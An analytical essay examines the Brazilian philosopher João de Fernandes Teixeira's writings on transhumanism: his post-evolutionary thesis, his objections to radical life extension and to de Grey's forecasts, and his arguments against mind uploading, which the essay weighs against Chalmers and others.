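# João de Fernandes Teixeira on transhumanism and the future of technology

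## Teixeira's work and his idea of a post-evolutionary human

João de Fernandes Teixeira is a Brazilian philosopher of mind who has written on artificial intelligence since 1990. In books and articles from 2010 to 2020, he argued that the human body no longer suits the world people have built, and that humans will increasingly have to join with machines to live in it. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds beyond their natural limits, share this diagnosis, but Teixeira does not share their hope of immortality. In 2018 he also doubted that technology would keep advancing indefinitely.

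### Career and writings

Teixeira earned a degree in philosophy at the University of São Paulo in 1977 and a master's in logic and the philosophy of science at the State University of Campinas in 1982. He did his doctorate at the University of Essex in England. In 1998 he did postdoctoral research at Tufts University in the United States under Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who thought a machine could in principle have a mind. He taught at São Paulo State University from 1982 to 1991 and moved to the Federal University of São Carlos in 1992, where he became a full professor. These details come from a note in Eduardo Camargo's review (2014) of *O cérebro e o robô*, one of Teixeira's later books.

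His main writings on humans and intelligent machines, in order of date, are these:

- *O que é inteligência artificial* (1990, second edition 2017), or "What is artificial intelligence", a short introduction for young readers. It was his first book after his return from Essex, at a time when, he recalls, Brazil had no book on the subject from a humanist and philosophical angle.
- *A mente pós-evolutiva* (2010), or "The post-evolutionary mind", a collection of essays on brain chips, cyborgs, humanoid robots and consciousness.
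- *O cérebro e o robô* (2015), or "The brain and the robot", on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and the ethical questions that they raise together.
- *O pesadelo de Descartes* (2018), or "Descartes' nightmare", which follows the project of mechanising the world from the seventeenth century to the internet and asks whether full automation is possible.
- *Transhumanism, immortality and the question of longevity* (2020), a nine-page article in English and his most direct treatment of transhumanism.
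- *A Filosofia da Mente no Século XXI* (2020), an article on why the relation between mind and brain puzzles people at all. He traces the puzzle to folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining people by their thoughts and wishes.

The account below of the 2010 and 2015 books relies on reviews. There is little record of his work after 2020. In January 2026 Nova Science Publishers published *The Cyborg's Brain*, a 130-page book on artificial intelligence and transhumanism by "John (Joao) Teixeira". According to the bookseller's description, the book argues that machines cannot fully repair themselves and that this limit may prevent full automation. He is probably the author, since the name fits and the argument is close to that of his 2018 book, but no source confirms it. Web searches found no magazine columns, interviews or other online texts by him from after 2020, though they did not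 cover lectures.

In 2015 Monica Aiub, Maria Eunice Quilici Gonzalez and Mariana Cláudia Broens edited a volume of fifteen essays on the posthuman for Teixeira's sixtieth birthday. Fagundes and Ferraz (2016), in their review *Discussões contemporâneas*, call him a pioneer of the philosophy of mind in Brazil. Gabriel Mograbi, a contributor to the volume, describes him as a materialist who nevertheless denies that mental states reduce to something simpler. Another contributor, Edna Alves de Souza, discusses what she calls his "minimalist physicalism", the view that the mind differs from matter but is still a natural phenomenon.

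The opening essay of *Filosofia da mente, ciência cognitiva e o pós-humano* is by Lucia Santaella, a Brazilian scholar of signs and digital culture. According to Machado and de Oliveira Santos Sobrinho's (2016) review of the book, she credits Teixeira with the view that mind and consciousness are not exclusive to living beings, so the distinction between the human and the artificial will not last long. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 article, in which life is the basis of consciousness. Either he changed his mind or one of the summaries is oversimplified.

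The birthday volume is a friendly source, and Machado wrote one of its chapters, but it also includes criticism. Mograbi sets out his disagreements with Teixeira, and Broens, Gonzalez and their co-authors treat the mechanical picture of the mind as a problem at the root of the transhumanist project.

### Transhumanism and the posthuman

Transhumanism is a programme, and the posthuman is its possible result, a being or condition so changed by technology that it no longer counts as human in the usual sense. Writers use these terms loosely. Ferrando (2019), a philosopher of posthumanism, treats "posthuman" as an umbrella term for several movements and divides transhumanism into libertarian, democratic and "extropian" currents, the last being the circle around the philosopher Max More. Teixeira's own terms also vary. Fagundes and Ferraz report that he calls the posthuman "trans-human", but in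 2010 he preferred a third word, for reasons given below.

The movement's best-known text, the Transhumanist Declaration, opens by predicting that science and technology will profoundly change humanity. It lists ageing, cognitive deficits, involuntary suffering and confinement to the Earth as limits people might overcome.

Teixeira's 2020 article gives a short history of these ideas, which he says writers have defended openly since the nineteenth century. He begins with the English biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted humanity to take control of its own evolution, followed by the geneticist John Haldane and, "more recently", John Bernal. He then turns to More, who he says formalised a transhumanist doctrine in the 1980s, and to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and wrote the Declaration. According to Camargo, the 2015 book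 discusses nearly the same people.

The outline is sound, but several details need correcting. Huxley was born in 1887 and belongs to the twentieth century. Bernal's book on the future of the human body came out in 1929, a few years after Haldane's *Daedalus* and almost three decades before Huxley's 1957 essay "Transhumanism", so Bernal was not a later figure. More's founding essay dates from 1990, although he helped start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Bostrom and Pearce did found the association, but a larger international group, including More, drafted the Declaration. The bioethicist whom Teixeira calls "Jean" Savulescu is Julian Savulescu.

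Teixeira is right about Huxley's aims. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of linking brains to computers, reproduces the key passage, in which Huxley starts from the misery of most human lives so far and concludes that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself". Huxley presents this as optional, but in Teixeira's argument humans have little choice.

### The post-evolutionary thesis

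The 2020 article begins, "Our bodies are obsolete." Teixeira says evolution shaped the human body for a hunter and gatherer who ran across the savannah with a spear, and its anatomy and physiology have not changed in 100,000 years. Farming and tools then changed how people live, and most now sit for much of the day and have to exercise on purpose to keep their muscles. Storing as much glucose as possible helped people cross the savannah when food was scarce, he adds, but it leads to diabetes in a person with a full refrigerator.

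He therefore sees civilisation as a paradox. People created it for protection, and it has become what he calls an interface between them and their environment, which preserves them but also weakens them and makes them ill. Digital life weakens them further because the virtual world offers the body no physical resistance.

Teixeira then argues that human biological evolution has stalled because civilisation "prevents natural selection from occurring" by shielding people from the dangers that used to kill the less fit. Medicine, meanwhile, keeps lengthening life. He calls the result a "morbid combination" of longer lives and declining bodies, with no natural process left to correct the decline.

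Teixeira predicts that within a few decades people could live to 160. They will need devices to keep the heart pumping and the legs moving, and chips in the brain to preserve memory. They will give up on regenerative medicine, which only restores the body, once they see that survival requires using machines to extend the body's powers. Evolution used to extend those powers, but did so "capriciously and slowly".

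Teixeira calls the coming age parabiosis, "our association with dry life forms", by which he means machines. Physiologists use the word for the surgical joining of two animals so that they share a blood supply, but Teixeira does not mean this. He also uses the more familiar "symbiosis", both in this article and in the 2018 book.

Teixeira may not endorse all this as fully as his confident future tense suggests. He attributes the claim that humans must merge with machines for the species to survive to "some transhumanists", such as the physicist Michio Kaku. But he ends the same paragraph in the first person plural, warning that "we need to live up to the technology we produce" or become obsolete, and Camargo found him making the same demand in his own name in the 2015 book. He is more reserved in the article's conclusion, where he calls transhumanism "still visionary" and recommends its scenarios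 as thought experiments and warnings. The most reasonable reading is that in 2020 he accepted the diagnosis as fact but was less sure of the forecast.

By 2018 Teixeira was also describing the association with machines as a present condition rather than a rescue. In *O pesadelo de Descartes* he counts the transhumanists among the "prophets" of technology and says that people already live in a strange and risky symbiosis with machines that keep breaking down. He does not think that they can leave it, and he writes that technology has become an inseparable part of the human *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a given organism inhabits it.

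The word "post-evolutionary" comes from Teixeira's 2010 book. In a review of the book, the German semiotician Winfried Nöth quotes the passage in which Teixeira explains his choice. Teixeira says that some people call the coming world posthuman, or a world of "neurodigital convergence". He prefers "post-evolutionary" because the main feature of that world is that the human body and brain cannot go on evolving, which forces the species into parabiosis. The word is more informative than "posthuman", which only describes where humans may end up, because it gives a cause. It is also riskier, since it fits only if human evolution has ended.

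### Objections to the thesis

Nöth recommends the book but thinks that this word contradicts its subject. Machines evolve too, he says, and ever faster, which is why engineers speak of "generations" and "families" of computers. He considers it anthropocentric to declare evolution over because human bodies have stopped changing. He also argues, following an earlier book by Santaella that Teixeira had not cited, that the evolution of machines is the evolution of the human brain outside the skull. If so, people who connect themselves to computers have not left evolution behind.

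Teixeira has a fair reply to the first half of this. The passage Nöth quotes is only about the human body and brain, so rapid progress in machines does not contradict it. His argument depends on that progress, since without it there would be no machines worth joining. He could add that "generations" of computers is a figure of speech. Computers do not reproduce, and a new model differs from the last because engineers designed it to.

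The second half is harder for him to answer. If tools are extensions of the brain, then human evolution has changed its means and may even have sped up. Teixeira could reply that tools are not inherited through the genes, but this would only show that *biological* evolution has ended, and "post-evolutionary" means more than that. By 2015 he seems to have moved towards Nöth's position. According to Camargo, Teixeira describes research that connects living neurons to robots as a way to continue evolution by combining living beings with prostheses. If evolution continues in this way, humans are not post-evolutionary in the ordinary sense of the word.

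Both men take for granted that the human body has stopped evolving, and this is the weakest premise in the argument. Natural selection occurs whenever inherited differences between individuals affect how many children they leave. Teixeira is right that civilisation has greatly reduced early death, and where nearly every child reaches adulthood, selection against many once-fatal weaknesses is much weaker than it was. But adults still differ in whether they have children, how many and when, and selection continues wherever inherited traits influence those differences. Among women in the long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, those who had their first child earlier and reached menopause later tended to have more children, and both traits are partly heritable.

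Human physiology has also changed in the past 100,000 years. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among herding peoples within roughly the last 10,000 years because they kept cattle, so civilisation created this selection pressure rather than blocking it.

The article also confuses weakening within a lifetime with weakening that is inherited. Muscles that waste in an office chair do so within one lifetime, and the children of sedentary parents do not inherit the loss. The same is true of much of the harm caused by a modern diet. (The body's reserve of glucose is small, and most surplus energy becomes fat.) Both are cases of what biologists call mismatch, in which a body adapted to one environment has to live in another. Mismatch supports Teixeira's opening claim, but it is not evidence that evolution has stopped, because it requires only that culture change faster than genes.

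Teixeira could therefore drop the claim that evolution has stalled and say instead that it is too slow. In 2020 he already wavered between the two, writing both that evolution has stalled and that civilisation increasingly slows it. The second claim is much easier to defend, because the ability to digest milk took thousands of years to spread and the smartphone took about ten. But it supports a weaker conclusion. If the problem is a gap between bodies and surroundings, people can also narrow it by changing their surroundings, by exercising, as Teixeira himself mentions, or by altering genes, as many transhumanists propose. Machines are then one remedy among several, and nothing "forces" the species into parabiosis.

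On the standard biological account, evolution never did much to repair ageing bodies, though Teixeira presents this as a job it used to do and can no longer finish. Selection acts weakly on whatever happens after people have had their children, so even without medicine it would do little to produce hearts and memories that are sound at 120, let alone 160. If people come to need mechanical hearts and memory chips at that age, it will be because medicine has kept them alive past the age to which selection ever maintained the body. That case for joining with machines depends on how long people will live, and it would be just as strong if human evolution had never slowed.

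## Human enhancement, longer life and the value of death

In his 2020 article, Teixeira describes the transhumanists' plans to increase human abilities but comments little on them. Most of his objections are to their plans to extend life.

### Changing genes and brains

In Teixeira's account, transhumanists see evolution so far as a long process of trial and error that people could direct more efficiently by editing the human genome. Brain chips would let people speak a foreign language without effort, reason at the speed of a supercomputer and use Google as an extension of memory. Genetic changes and prostheses would produce tougher athletes.

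The most ambitious plan combines genetics with artificial intelligence. Many genes influence intelligence, and their interactions make them very hard to study. Teixeira describes a proposal to scan neurons and their DNA with nanorobots, machines small enough to travel through the brain. A superintelligent computer would use the scans to work out which genes raise intelligence and which limit it, and help to rewrite the genome.

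This plan addresses the wrong difficulty. A laboratory can read a person's genome from saliva, because nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA. It is harder to learn which variants affect intelligence. Each variant has a tiny effect and upbringing matters too, so researchers have to compare very large numbers of people, which even a perfect scan of one brain would not let them do.

It is hard to tell how much of this Teixeira believes. He introduces some of the ideas with "according to them", but states others as plain predictions, such as "We will know exactly which genes produce intelligence". He then describes the whole "biotechnological reform" as part of the transhumanists' programme and places them among the technological utopians, so he is probably summarising their views throughout.

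His 2018 book supports this reading. In it Teixeira says, as his own view, that genetic engineering always involves a risk because nobody can predict how an organism with altered DNA will develop. He compares DNA to a computer program and appeals to Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will work. But the proof does not rule out predicting what a particular program will do. A better reason for caution is that one gene often affects several traits, so changing it to alter one trait can also alter the others.

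Teixeira again mostly reports other people's views when he discusses parents choosing their children's genes. He says that Bostrom and Savulescu propose genetic reprogramming without fearing the charge of eugenics, and that several transhumanists criticise parents who would rely on "nature's genetic lottery". He adds in his own voice that the gene-editing technique CRISPR is fulfilling a prediction by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "genetic supermarket" where parents order the traits they want. But in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) Nozick was recommending the idea more than predicting it, because no central authority would decide what future people should be like. CRISPR is also still far from offering parents that choice, since it can correct some single-gene diseases but gives them little control over traits that depend on thousands of variants.

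### Improve or become obsolete

Teixeira seems to have found one argument for enhancement more persuasive than the rest. According to this argument, the human brain already processes information too slowly for the technology around it. People who cannot keep up will become obsolete, or their technology will dominate them. Only genetic change or a closer association with machines can close the gap, so the species needs one or the other to survive.

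Teixeira credits the conclusion to Kaku and others but makes the claim about the slow brain without attribution. In the same sentence he calls improvement through genes or a neuroprosthesis (a device connected to the nervous system that restores or extends one of its functions) "an inevitable and urgent task". He had already demanded in 2015 that people live up to their technology, so he probably accepted that they must keep pace with it, but it is less clear that he thought these remedies would work.

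The argument moves too quickly from people being slow to people being obsolete. A tool becomes obsolete when something else does its job better, but a person does not exist to do one job. Calculators are better than everyone at arithmetic, and they have made nobody obsolete. Machines can take people's jobs, a danger that occupies much of the 2018 book, but brain implants are only one possible response to unemployment, and an odd one to try first. Domination by technology would be worse, but people could also prevent it by restricting the technology.

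### Access, uniformity and public debate

Teixeira had proposed something like this in 2015. According to Camargo, Teixeira's great concern in *O cérebro e o robô* was that inventions have so far been imposed on people, who accept them passively. He wanted societies to discuss some technologies before they spread and to influence their course democratically. But if societies can do that, they do not have to upgrade human beings to match whatever engineers build. This weakens the demand that people live up to their technology, and Camargo reports no attempt to reconcile that demand with the call for debate.

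By 2018 Teixeira sounded less hopeful. He wrote that declaring oneself for or against technology no longer makes any difference, because technology has already run people over. He still thought researchers could reflect on the ethical and political consequences of what they develop. He also said that longevity needs discussion but runs into religious and bioethical taboos.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with debating a technology before it spreads. Early on, people can still change the technology's course but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. If Teixeira is right that altered DNA has unpredictable results, genetic enhancement is a clear example, and societies would have to reconsider their decisions as evidence came in rather than rely on a single debate at the start.

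Teixeira's other worries, which Camargo presents as questions, are whether enhancements will reach everyone or only privileged groups, and whether they will reduce biodiversity and make the human species much more uniform. Wider access could ease the first problem but worsen the second. If only the rich can buy enhancements, people may become more unequal in ability, but if everyone can have them and most parents want the same traits, people may become more alike, even without the central authority that Nozick feared. Nothing in Camargo's summary suggests that Teixeira noticed this conflict, and Camargo would have welcomed a deeper philosophical treatment of access.

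### Longer lives without better years

Teixeira begins his objection to the longevity programme with old age as it is now. He writes in the 2020 article that medicine has brought "a quantitative gain in longevity, but not a qualitative one". He describes people of 80 or 90 who lose their mobility or develop Alzheimer's disease, move into institutions and spend their last years "pacified by soap operas and tranquilizers". He asks what use it would be to live to 160 and spend the last 20 years in bed.

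He also argues that the world changes so much over a lifetime that old people no longer understand it. He says that so many generations with such different outlooks have never lived at the same time before, and that the old come to look like caricatures with outdated ideas.

He cites Thomas Hobbes and Sigmund Freud in support, but Hobbes gives him little. In his famous line about life being "nasty, brutish and short", Hobbes is describing people without a government, and he counts the shortness of their lives as one of the things wrong with them. Freud does question the value of a long life, but only one full of misery.

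Teixeira is right that health has not kept up with survival, though he overstates the point. The World Health Organization estimates that global life expectancy rose from about 67 years in 2000 to about 73 in 2019. Over the same period, healthy life expectancy, which discounts years of illness and disability, rose from about 58 to about 64. So most of the added years were healthy, although the period of ill health also grew a little.

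Transhumanists who seek longer life want to get rid of this period. *Tragedy and delight*, a 2011 article on the ethics of slowing ageing, separates two effects that Teixeira does not distinguish. Slower ageing would make illness rarer at any given age, which would relieve suffering on a huge scale. It would also lengthen life, perhaps to 150, which many people find unnerving. Misery in nursing homes is a reason to want the first effect. Teixeira's complaint about outliving one's world is a stronger objection to longer life, because a healthy person of 150 would have seen even more change than a frail person of 90.

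In 2018 he had added an economic objection. Technology lengthens life, but automation reduces the payroll contributions that fund pensions. People who live longer also work longer, which delays openings for the young. Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, had already addressed the pension problem in *Escape Velocity* (2004), where he predicted that retirement benefits would disappear because nobody would be frail. If his treatments worked, this would solve the pension problem but make the shortage of openings worse. De Grey also shared Teixeira's concern about access, and warned that there would be violence if only some people could get the treatments.

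### De Grey's treatments and who would test them

Teixeira discusses de Grey's later book *Ending Aging* (2007), which predicts lives of a thousand years. Teixeira describes "longevity escape velocity" as a package of treatments that repair the wear of ageing, but the term refers to a rate of medical progress. De Grey calls his proposed package of treatments, which includes seven kinds of repair, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence.

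At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, the two changes would roughly cancel out (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99), and a person's risk would stop rising as they aged. With faster progress, their remaining life expectancy would grow. An early treatment that added 20 years would give its users time to benefit from the next, so no single treatment would have to extend life to 1,000 years. De Grey therefore estimated that the first person to reach 1,000 might be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. All this depends on very fast progress continuing indefinitely.

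As evidence that de Grey may be right, Teixeira says that mice given new treatments now live 1,500 days, against an average of about 360. He gives no source, and the comparison is wrong. *Bench to bedside* (Lamming, 2026) collects mouse experiments with rapamycin, a drug that doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs. Rapamycin has extended the lives of mice more reliably than any other drug. Most groups of untreated mice had median lifespans of about 700 to 960 days, and the lowest median was 509. Rapamycin typically added 10 to 30 per cent, and in some experiments it had no significant effect. A few mice with mutations that block growth hormone have lived past 1,500 days, but they were born with the mutation.

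De Grey set a more demanding test, in which scientists would treble the remaining life of mice from a long-lived strain that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span. In 2004 he thought this would probably happen within ten years if funded at about $100 million a year. In the first large rapamycin experiment, treatment began at 20 months, and median lifespan rose by 9 per cent in males and 13 per cent in females. That lengthened a typical mouse's remaining life by roughly 35 to 40 per cent, compared with the 200 per cent increase de Grey wanted.

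Teixeira sees a dilemma in testing treatments on people after they have worked in mice. The usual volunteers for new drugs, he says, have incurable diseases and little time left. De Grey can't use them because their illnesses would confuse the results. He needs healthy old people, who have the most to lose. Teixeira imagines an active person of over 80 with nothing worse than mild high blood pressure, and asks whether such a person would risk their remaining years for the chance of another three or four decades. Elderly millionaires could pay someone very poor to take the risk, with money for the family if the treatment failed, but he considers this "ethically inadmissible". He concludes that perhaps people can only wait for medicine to advance gradually.

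Teixeira is mistaken about who usually volunteers for the first trials of new drugs. Dying patients often test new cancer drugs, but most other drugs are first tested on healthy people, who are usually paid and often young. Payment is therefore not wrong in itself. The millionaire's bargain he describes is objectionable because it uses someone's poverty to get them to accept a danger that others would refuse.

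Healthy older people have also volunteered for rapamycin trials. In the PEARL trial, reported in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year*, Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025) gave healthy adults a weekly dose of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. Of 125 participants, 114 finished. *Which Approach to Choose to Counteract Musculoskeletal Aging*, a 2025 review, gives their ages as 50 to 85. It also describes a trial in which Kraig and colleagues recruited 25 healthy people aged 70 to 95, eleven of whom took rapamycin. These volunteers closely resemble the person Teixeira imagined. Lamming cites an estimate that at least 18,000 people take the drug against ageing on private prescription, outside any trial.

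The PEARL results were modest. Rapamycin did not change the main outcome, the amount of fat around the internal organs, and side effects were about as common as with the placebo. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but there were only eight of them. The preparation delivered about a third as much of the drug to the blood as the standard product. All the investigators worked for AgelessRx, a company that sells longevity treatments. Rapamycin can also do harm. In a 13-week trial with 40 inactive adults, Lamming reports, those who took it benefited less from exercise, and one developed pneumonia.

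So recruitment is easier than Teixeira thought, but the volunteers did not face quite the choice he described. He asked about a treatment "never tested before", but doctors have prescribed rapamycin since 1999 and know its main risks. Researchers can often reduce the danger by starting with drugs that sick people already take. His question would still apply to a completely new gene therapy against ageing.

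The time needed for testing is a bigger problem for de Grey's forecast than the difficulty of finding volunteers. These trials lasted months and measured fat, muscle or the response to vaccines, and nobody can show in 48 weeks that a drug adds 30 years to life. If each new treatment needs decades of testing, medicine is unlikely to progress as fast as his forecast requires.

### The argument from finitude

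Teixeira's deepest objection would apply even if the treatments worked and were safe. He writes that "without finitude life loses its meaning". The argument can be set out like this:

1. People know that their lives are short and that they will die, but not when.
2. This knowledge leads them to form values, set priorities and try to make the best of their lives.
3. In an infinite or extremely long life, nothing would lead them to do so.
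4. A life without values and priorities has no meaning.
5. An infinite or extremely long life would therefore have no meaning.

He also concludes that immortality can never be more than a wish. That does not follow, because an immortal life might be possible even if it were meaningless.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Teixeira does not mention, reached a similar conclusion in his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case. The essay discusses a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos, who has lived for more than 300 years thanks to an elixir, has lost interest in everything and refuses another dose. Williams thought that projects give people a reason to go on living, and that anyone who lived for ever would eventually run out of them. Teixeira fears the loss of urgency rather than the boredom that worried Williams.

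John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replies to Williams in *Life Is Good*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. He sees no reason why people should run out of projects if they vary them, for instance by leaving physics to play the piano or walk with a friend and returning to it refreshed. Ordinary lives also contain boredom and failed relationships, yet nobody calls them meaningless, so he suspects critics of a double standard. He thinks even a life without projects could contain enough pleasure to be better than death, and compares it to a dull transatlantic flight, on which bored passengers do not want the plane to explode.

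Fischer was replying to the worry about boredom, but part of his reply also counts against Teixeira's argument. People value friendship and understanding for their own sake, not because time is short. Even with endless time, people would still have to set priorities, because they could not do everything at once and a child would still grow up only once. Teixeira could fairly answer that mistakes would matter less if there were always time to correct them, but this would make choices less urgent, not pointless. The weak step in his argument is therefore the claim that only a shortage of time could lead people to set priorities.

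The argument also does not fit de Grey's proposals well. People who no longer aged would still die in accidents and epidemics, and they would not know when, so their lives would still be finite and uncertain. Of the features Teixeira mentions, their lives would lack only brevity. His case against the proposals therefore depends on the words "extremely long", and he never says how long that is.

A lifespan of 160 years would hardly make life meaningless, since someone who lived that long would still know that death was coming and have to choose what to do first. Nobody thinks that a person who dies at 90 has had a less meaningful life than one who dies at 45 merely because it was twice as long. *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism*, a 2023 article, argues that even if living for ever removed meaning, living significantly longer need not. It suggests that boredom becomes a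 serious objection only after many thousands of years.

That may be too generous, since Elina gave up after just over three centuries. *When Death Comes Too Late* (Hauskeller, 2021) defends Williams with the more modest claim that people *might* run out of things to live for, and that anyone who did would have died too late. But this can also happen at 80, and it is no reason to deny more years to those who still have something to live for. When Teixeira discusses living to 160, he asks about the 20 years in bed and does not use the argument from finitude.

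## Uploading a mind and building one

Some transhumanists hope to escape death by uploading rather than by repairing the body. Uploading means copying a person's brain into a computer or network, where the person is supposed to live on. In his 2018 book, Teixeira dismissed the idea in passing as "a scientific parody of disincarnation", using the Brazilian spiritists' word for the soul's departure from the body. He gave his reasons in the 2020 article.

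### Bethany's plan

Teixeira's example is Bethany, a teenager in the 2019 television series *Years and Years* who wants to become transhuman. To her this means putting various technologies into her body and finally uploading her brain to the internet so that she can live forever. Teixeira also cites the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who he says expects uploading around 2100. But TechCentral's *The vain dream of electronic immortality* (2016) quotes Kurzweil telling a congress that it would be possible "in just over 30 years", which would put it in the 2040s.

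According to Teixeira, transhumanists see no philosophical problem here. They say that the body replaces all its cells every seven years, yet the person stays the same. If one person can have successive versions in time, she can also have several versions in space, perhaps as holograms in different places or even different universes.

Teixeira does not examine this analogy, although it is easy to criticize. The seven-year figure is a myth, since most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime. The analogy works better with molecules, which neurons do keep replacing, but this is a gradual change within one body. Bethany at 17 and Bethany at 24 never exist at the same time. Two Bethanys who did could quarrel, and one could die while the other lived.

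The Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, builds an argument on this difference. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts a copy, so that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. We would naturally say that Dave is BioDave, who keeps his house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat the case as a split, in which Dave survives as both beings without being strictly identical to either. Teixeira could have used the argument to get most of what he wanted without a theory of consciousness. His own arguments are more ambitious because they imply that the upload would not be anyone.

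He also explains why people want to believe in uploading. Bethany, he says, is running away from climate change, epidemics and a world in which algorithms make human work worthless. In his other article of 2020, Teixeira argues that people generally believe the mind is immortal because they cannot observe the brain mechanisms that produce their thoughts, which makes thought seem independent of the body, and because they cannot conceive of the end of their own experience. He therefore calls immortality an "inevitable illusion". His modern example is Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who thought that the mind was software and that people would one day download it. Minsky held that software, like the concept of a triangle, could not be destroyed.

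Teixeira answers that concepts do disappear when nobody thinks of them anymore, and that young people already do not know what a carburettor is. A simpler answer is that a program does nothing unless a machine runs it. An uploaded Bethany would depend on computers, which, as he complained in 2018, keep breaking down. But none of this shows that uploading is impossible, since people can want something for bad reasons and still get it.

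### The argument from life

Teixeira states his first argument in three sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An upload would be a simulation of a brain, produced from a digital description.
2. A simulation of a thing is not a replica of it, so a simulated brain would not be alive.
3. Intentionality, the capacity of a mental state to be about something, depends on life, and so does consciousness.
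4. An upload would therefore have neither.

The result, he says, would be "a huge virtual graveyard populated with holographs of humans".

The distinction between simulating and replicating is sound but not decisive. Chalmers points out that a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while being a computer depends only on how its parts work together. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on which of these consciousness resembles, so the argument depends on its third premise.

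Teixeira gives no reason for that premise in the article. Every being known to be conscious is alive, but they all also have nervous systems and evolved on Earth, so the observation can't show which of these features matters. Life alone is not enough unless plants such as grass are conscious too, so Teixeira would have to explain how life produces a mind. Perhaps an organism has a mind because it has to keep itself going, so things can go well or badly for it, while nothing is at stake for a program. This is a serious proposal, but a robot that had to find electricity and avoid damage would also have to keep itself going, and he would need to explain how its recharging differs from an organism's eating.

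Chalmers calls views like Teixeira's "biological" theories of consciousness. He prefers functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation rather than its material. He says nobody can explain how silicon could be conscious, but nobody can explain how neurons are conscious either. He knows of no difference in principle between them, so he thinks people should assume by default that both can be conscious. This is a good answer to anyone certain that uploads would be mindless, but it is less reassuring to someone about to be uploaded, because brains are known to produce consciousness and computers are not.

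### The argument from ownership

Teixeira's second argument is more original. It begins with a thought experiment that he attributes to the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. While you sleep, someone exchanges all the memories in your brain for another person's. On Locke's view, Teixeira says, you would lose your identity and take on the other person's. Teixeira asks whether you really would if you could not recognise the new memories as your own. A memory, he concludes, needs something more than its content to make it *mine*, and he thinks a file could not contain this extra thing:

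1. The content of a representation does not make it mine. A house, or the idea of a house, is the same whether or not it belongs to me.
2. If a second representation made the first one mine, the second would also have to be mine. It would need a third, and so on without end.
3. What makes my representations mine is therefore not a representation.
4. An uploaded brain is a file of representations.
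5. The file would therefore lack what made the representations Bethany's, and she would lose her self.

Locke is awkward to cite in support here, because he holds that a person goes wherever her consciousness goes, whatever carries it. In his example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler and brings with it the consciousness of the prince's past. Locke says the result is the same person as the prince, even if others take him for the cobbler. If an upload consciously remembered Bethany's childhood as its own, Locke's theory would count it as Bethany.

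Teixeira's question is an objection to Locke, but his sleeper is a strange case. Someone who woke with none of their old memories would have nothing to compare the new ones with, and would presumably take them for their own. The new memories could seem foreign only if something besides memory had remained. There is some evidence that people can remember events from their lives without feeling that the memories belong to them. In 2012 the psychologist Stanley Klein and the philosopher Shaun Nichols described a man, R.B., who had this experience after an accident. The feeling of ownership later returned. His case supports Teixeira's claim that content is not enough. But it also suggests that the sense of ownership depends on something the brain does, which injury can interrupt and a good enough emulation might also do.

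Teixeira takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein the point that it is very hard to say what "my representations" means. He names no text, but the *Tractatus* contains a similar idea, that nothing in the visual field shows that an eye is seeing it. This supports the first premise but not the conclusion, because Wittgenstein also denies that the world contains any thinking subject, which would leave Bethany with no self to lose.

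The regress is convincing, but Teixeira draws too much from it. He says that the fact that a representation is mine cannot itself be represented. Yet "this headache is mine" is an ordinary thought, and often a true one. The regress shows only that having this thought is not what makes the headache mine. His own example of a house suggests what might make it mine. A house belongs to someone because of her relation to it, established by a sale and a deed, and not because of any feature of the bricks. A memory could likewise be Bethany's because of its place in the system that stores, recalls and acts on it.

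The argument fails at its fourth premise. Nobody thinks that a scan stored on a disk has a self, but people who propose uploading want to run the scan. In the upload that Chalmers describes, a computational element duplicates the input and output of each neuron, and the system is connected to artificial eyes, ears and limbs. If Bethany's brain makes her memories hers by what it does with them, a computer that did the same would also make them somebody's.

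Teixeira could reply that the computer would only simulate this activity, but then he would be relying on the argument from life again. Living brains also store representations, and something stops the regress in them. Unless he can explain why only a living thing could stop it, the argument from ownership adds nothing to his case against uploading.

### Replacing the brain bit by bit

Chalmers has a stronger reply, which starts with the brain itself rather than a file. Tiny devices enter the brain, and each learns to imitate one neuron. When the imitation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, and the process continues until no neurons are left. Throughout, the person behaves exactly as she would have otherwise and says she feels the same.

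Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to extinguish a complete mind, which is hard to believe. If it faded, at some stage she might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that her consciousness would probably remain.

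This assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters, which nobody has shown. Teixeira also has a better answer to the fading case than Chalmers allows. If intentionality, like consciousness, depends on life, the woman's beliefs would fade along with her experience. She would not end up wrong about the colours, because she would no longer have any beliefs about them, while still saying the same things. This is consistent, but Teixeira would have to say that a woman with half her brain replaced only partly meant what she said, even though she talked as sensibly as before.

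Chalmers applies the same method to identity. He imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month, so that after 100 months nothing biological remains. Dave does not seem to die in any particular month, and if he survives every month, he survives the whole process. One can object that many small losses may add up to a large one, as they do when a man goes bald. But ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and people do not usually regard this as a gradual death.

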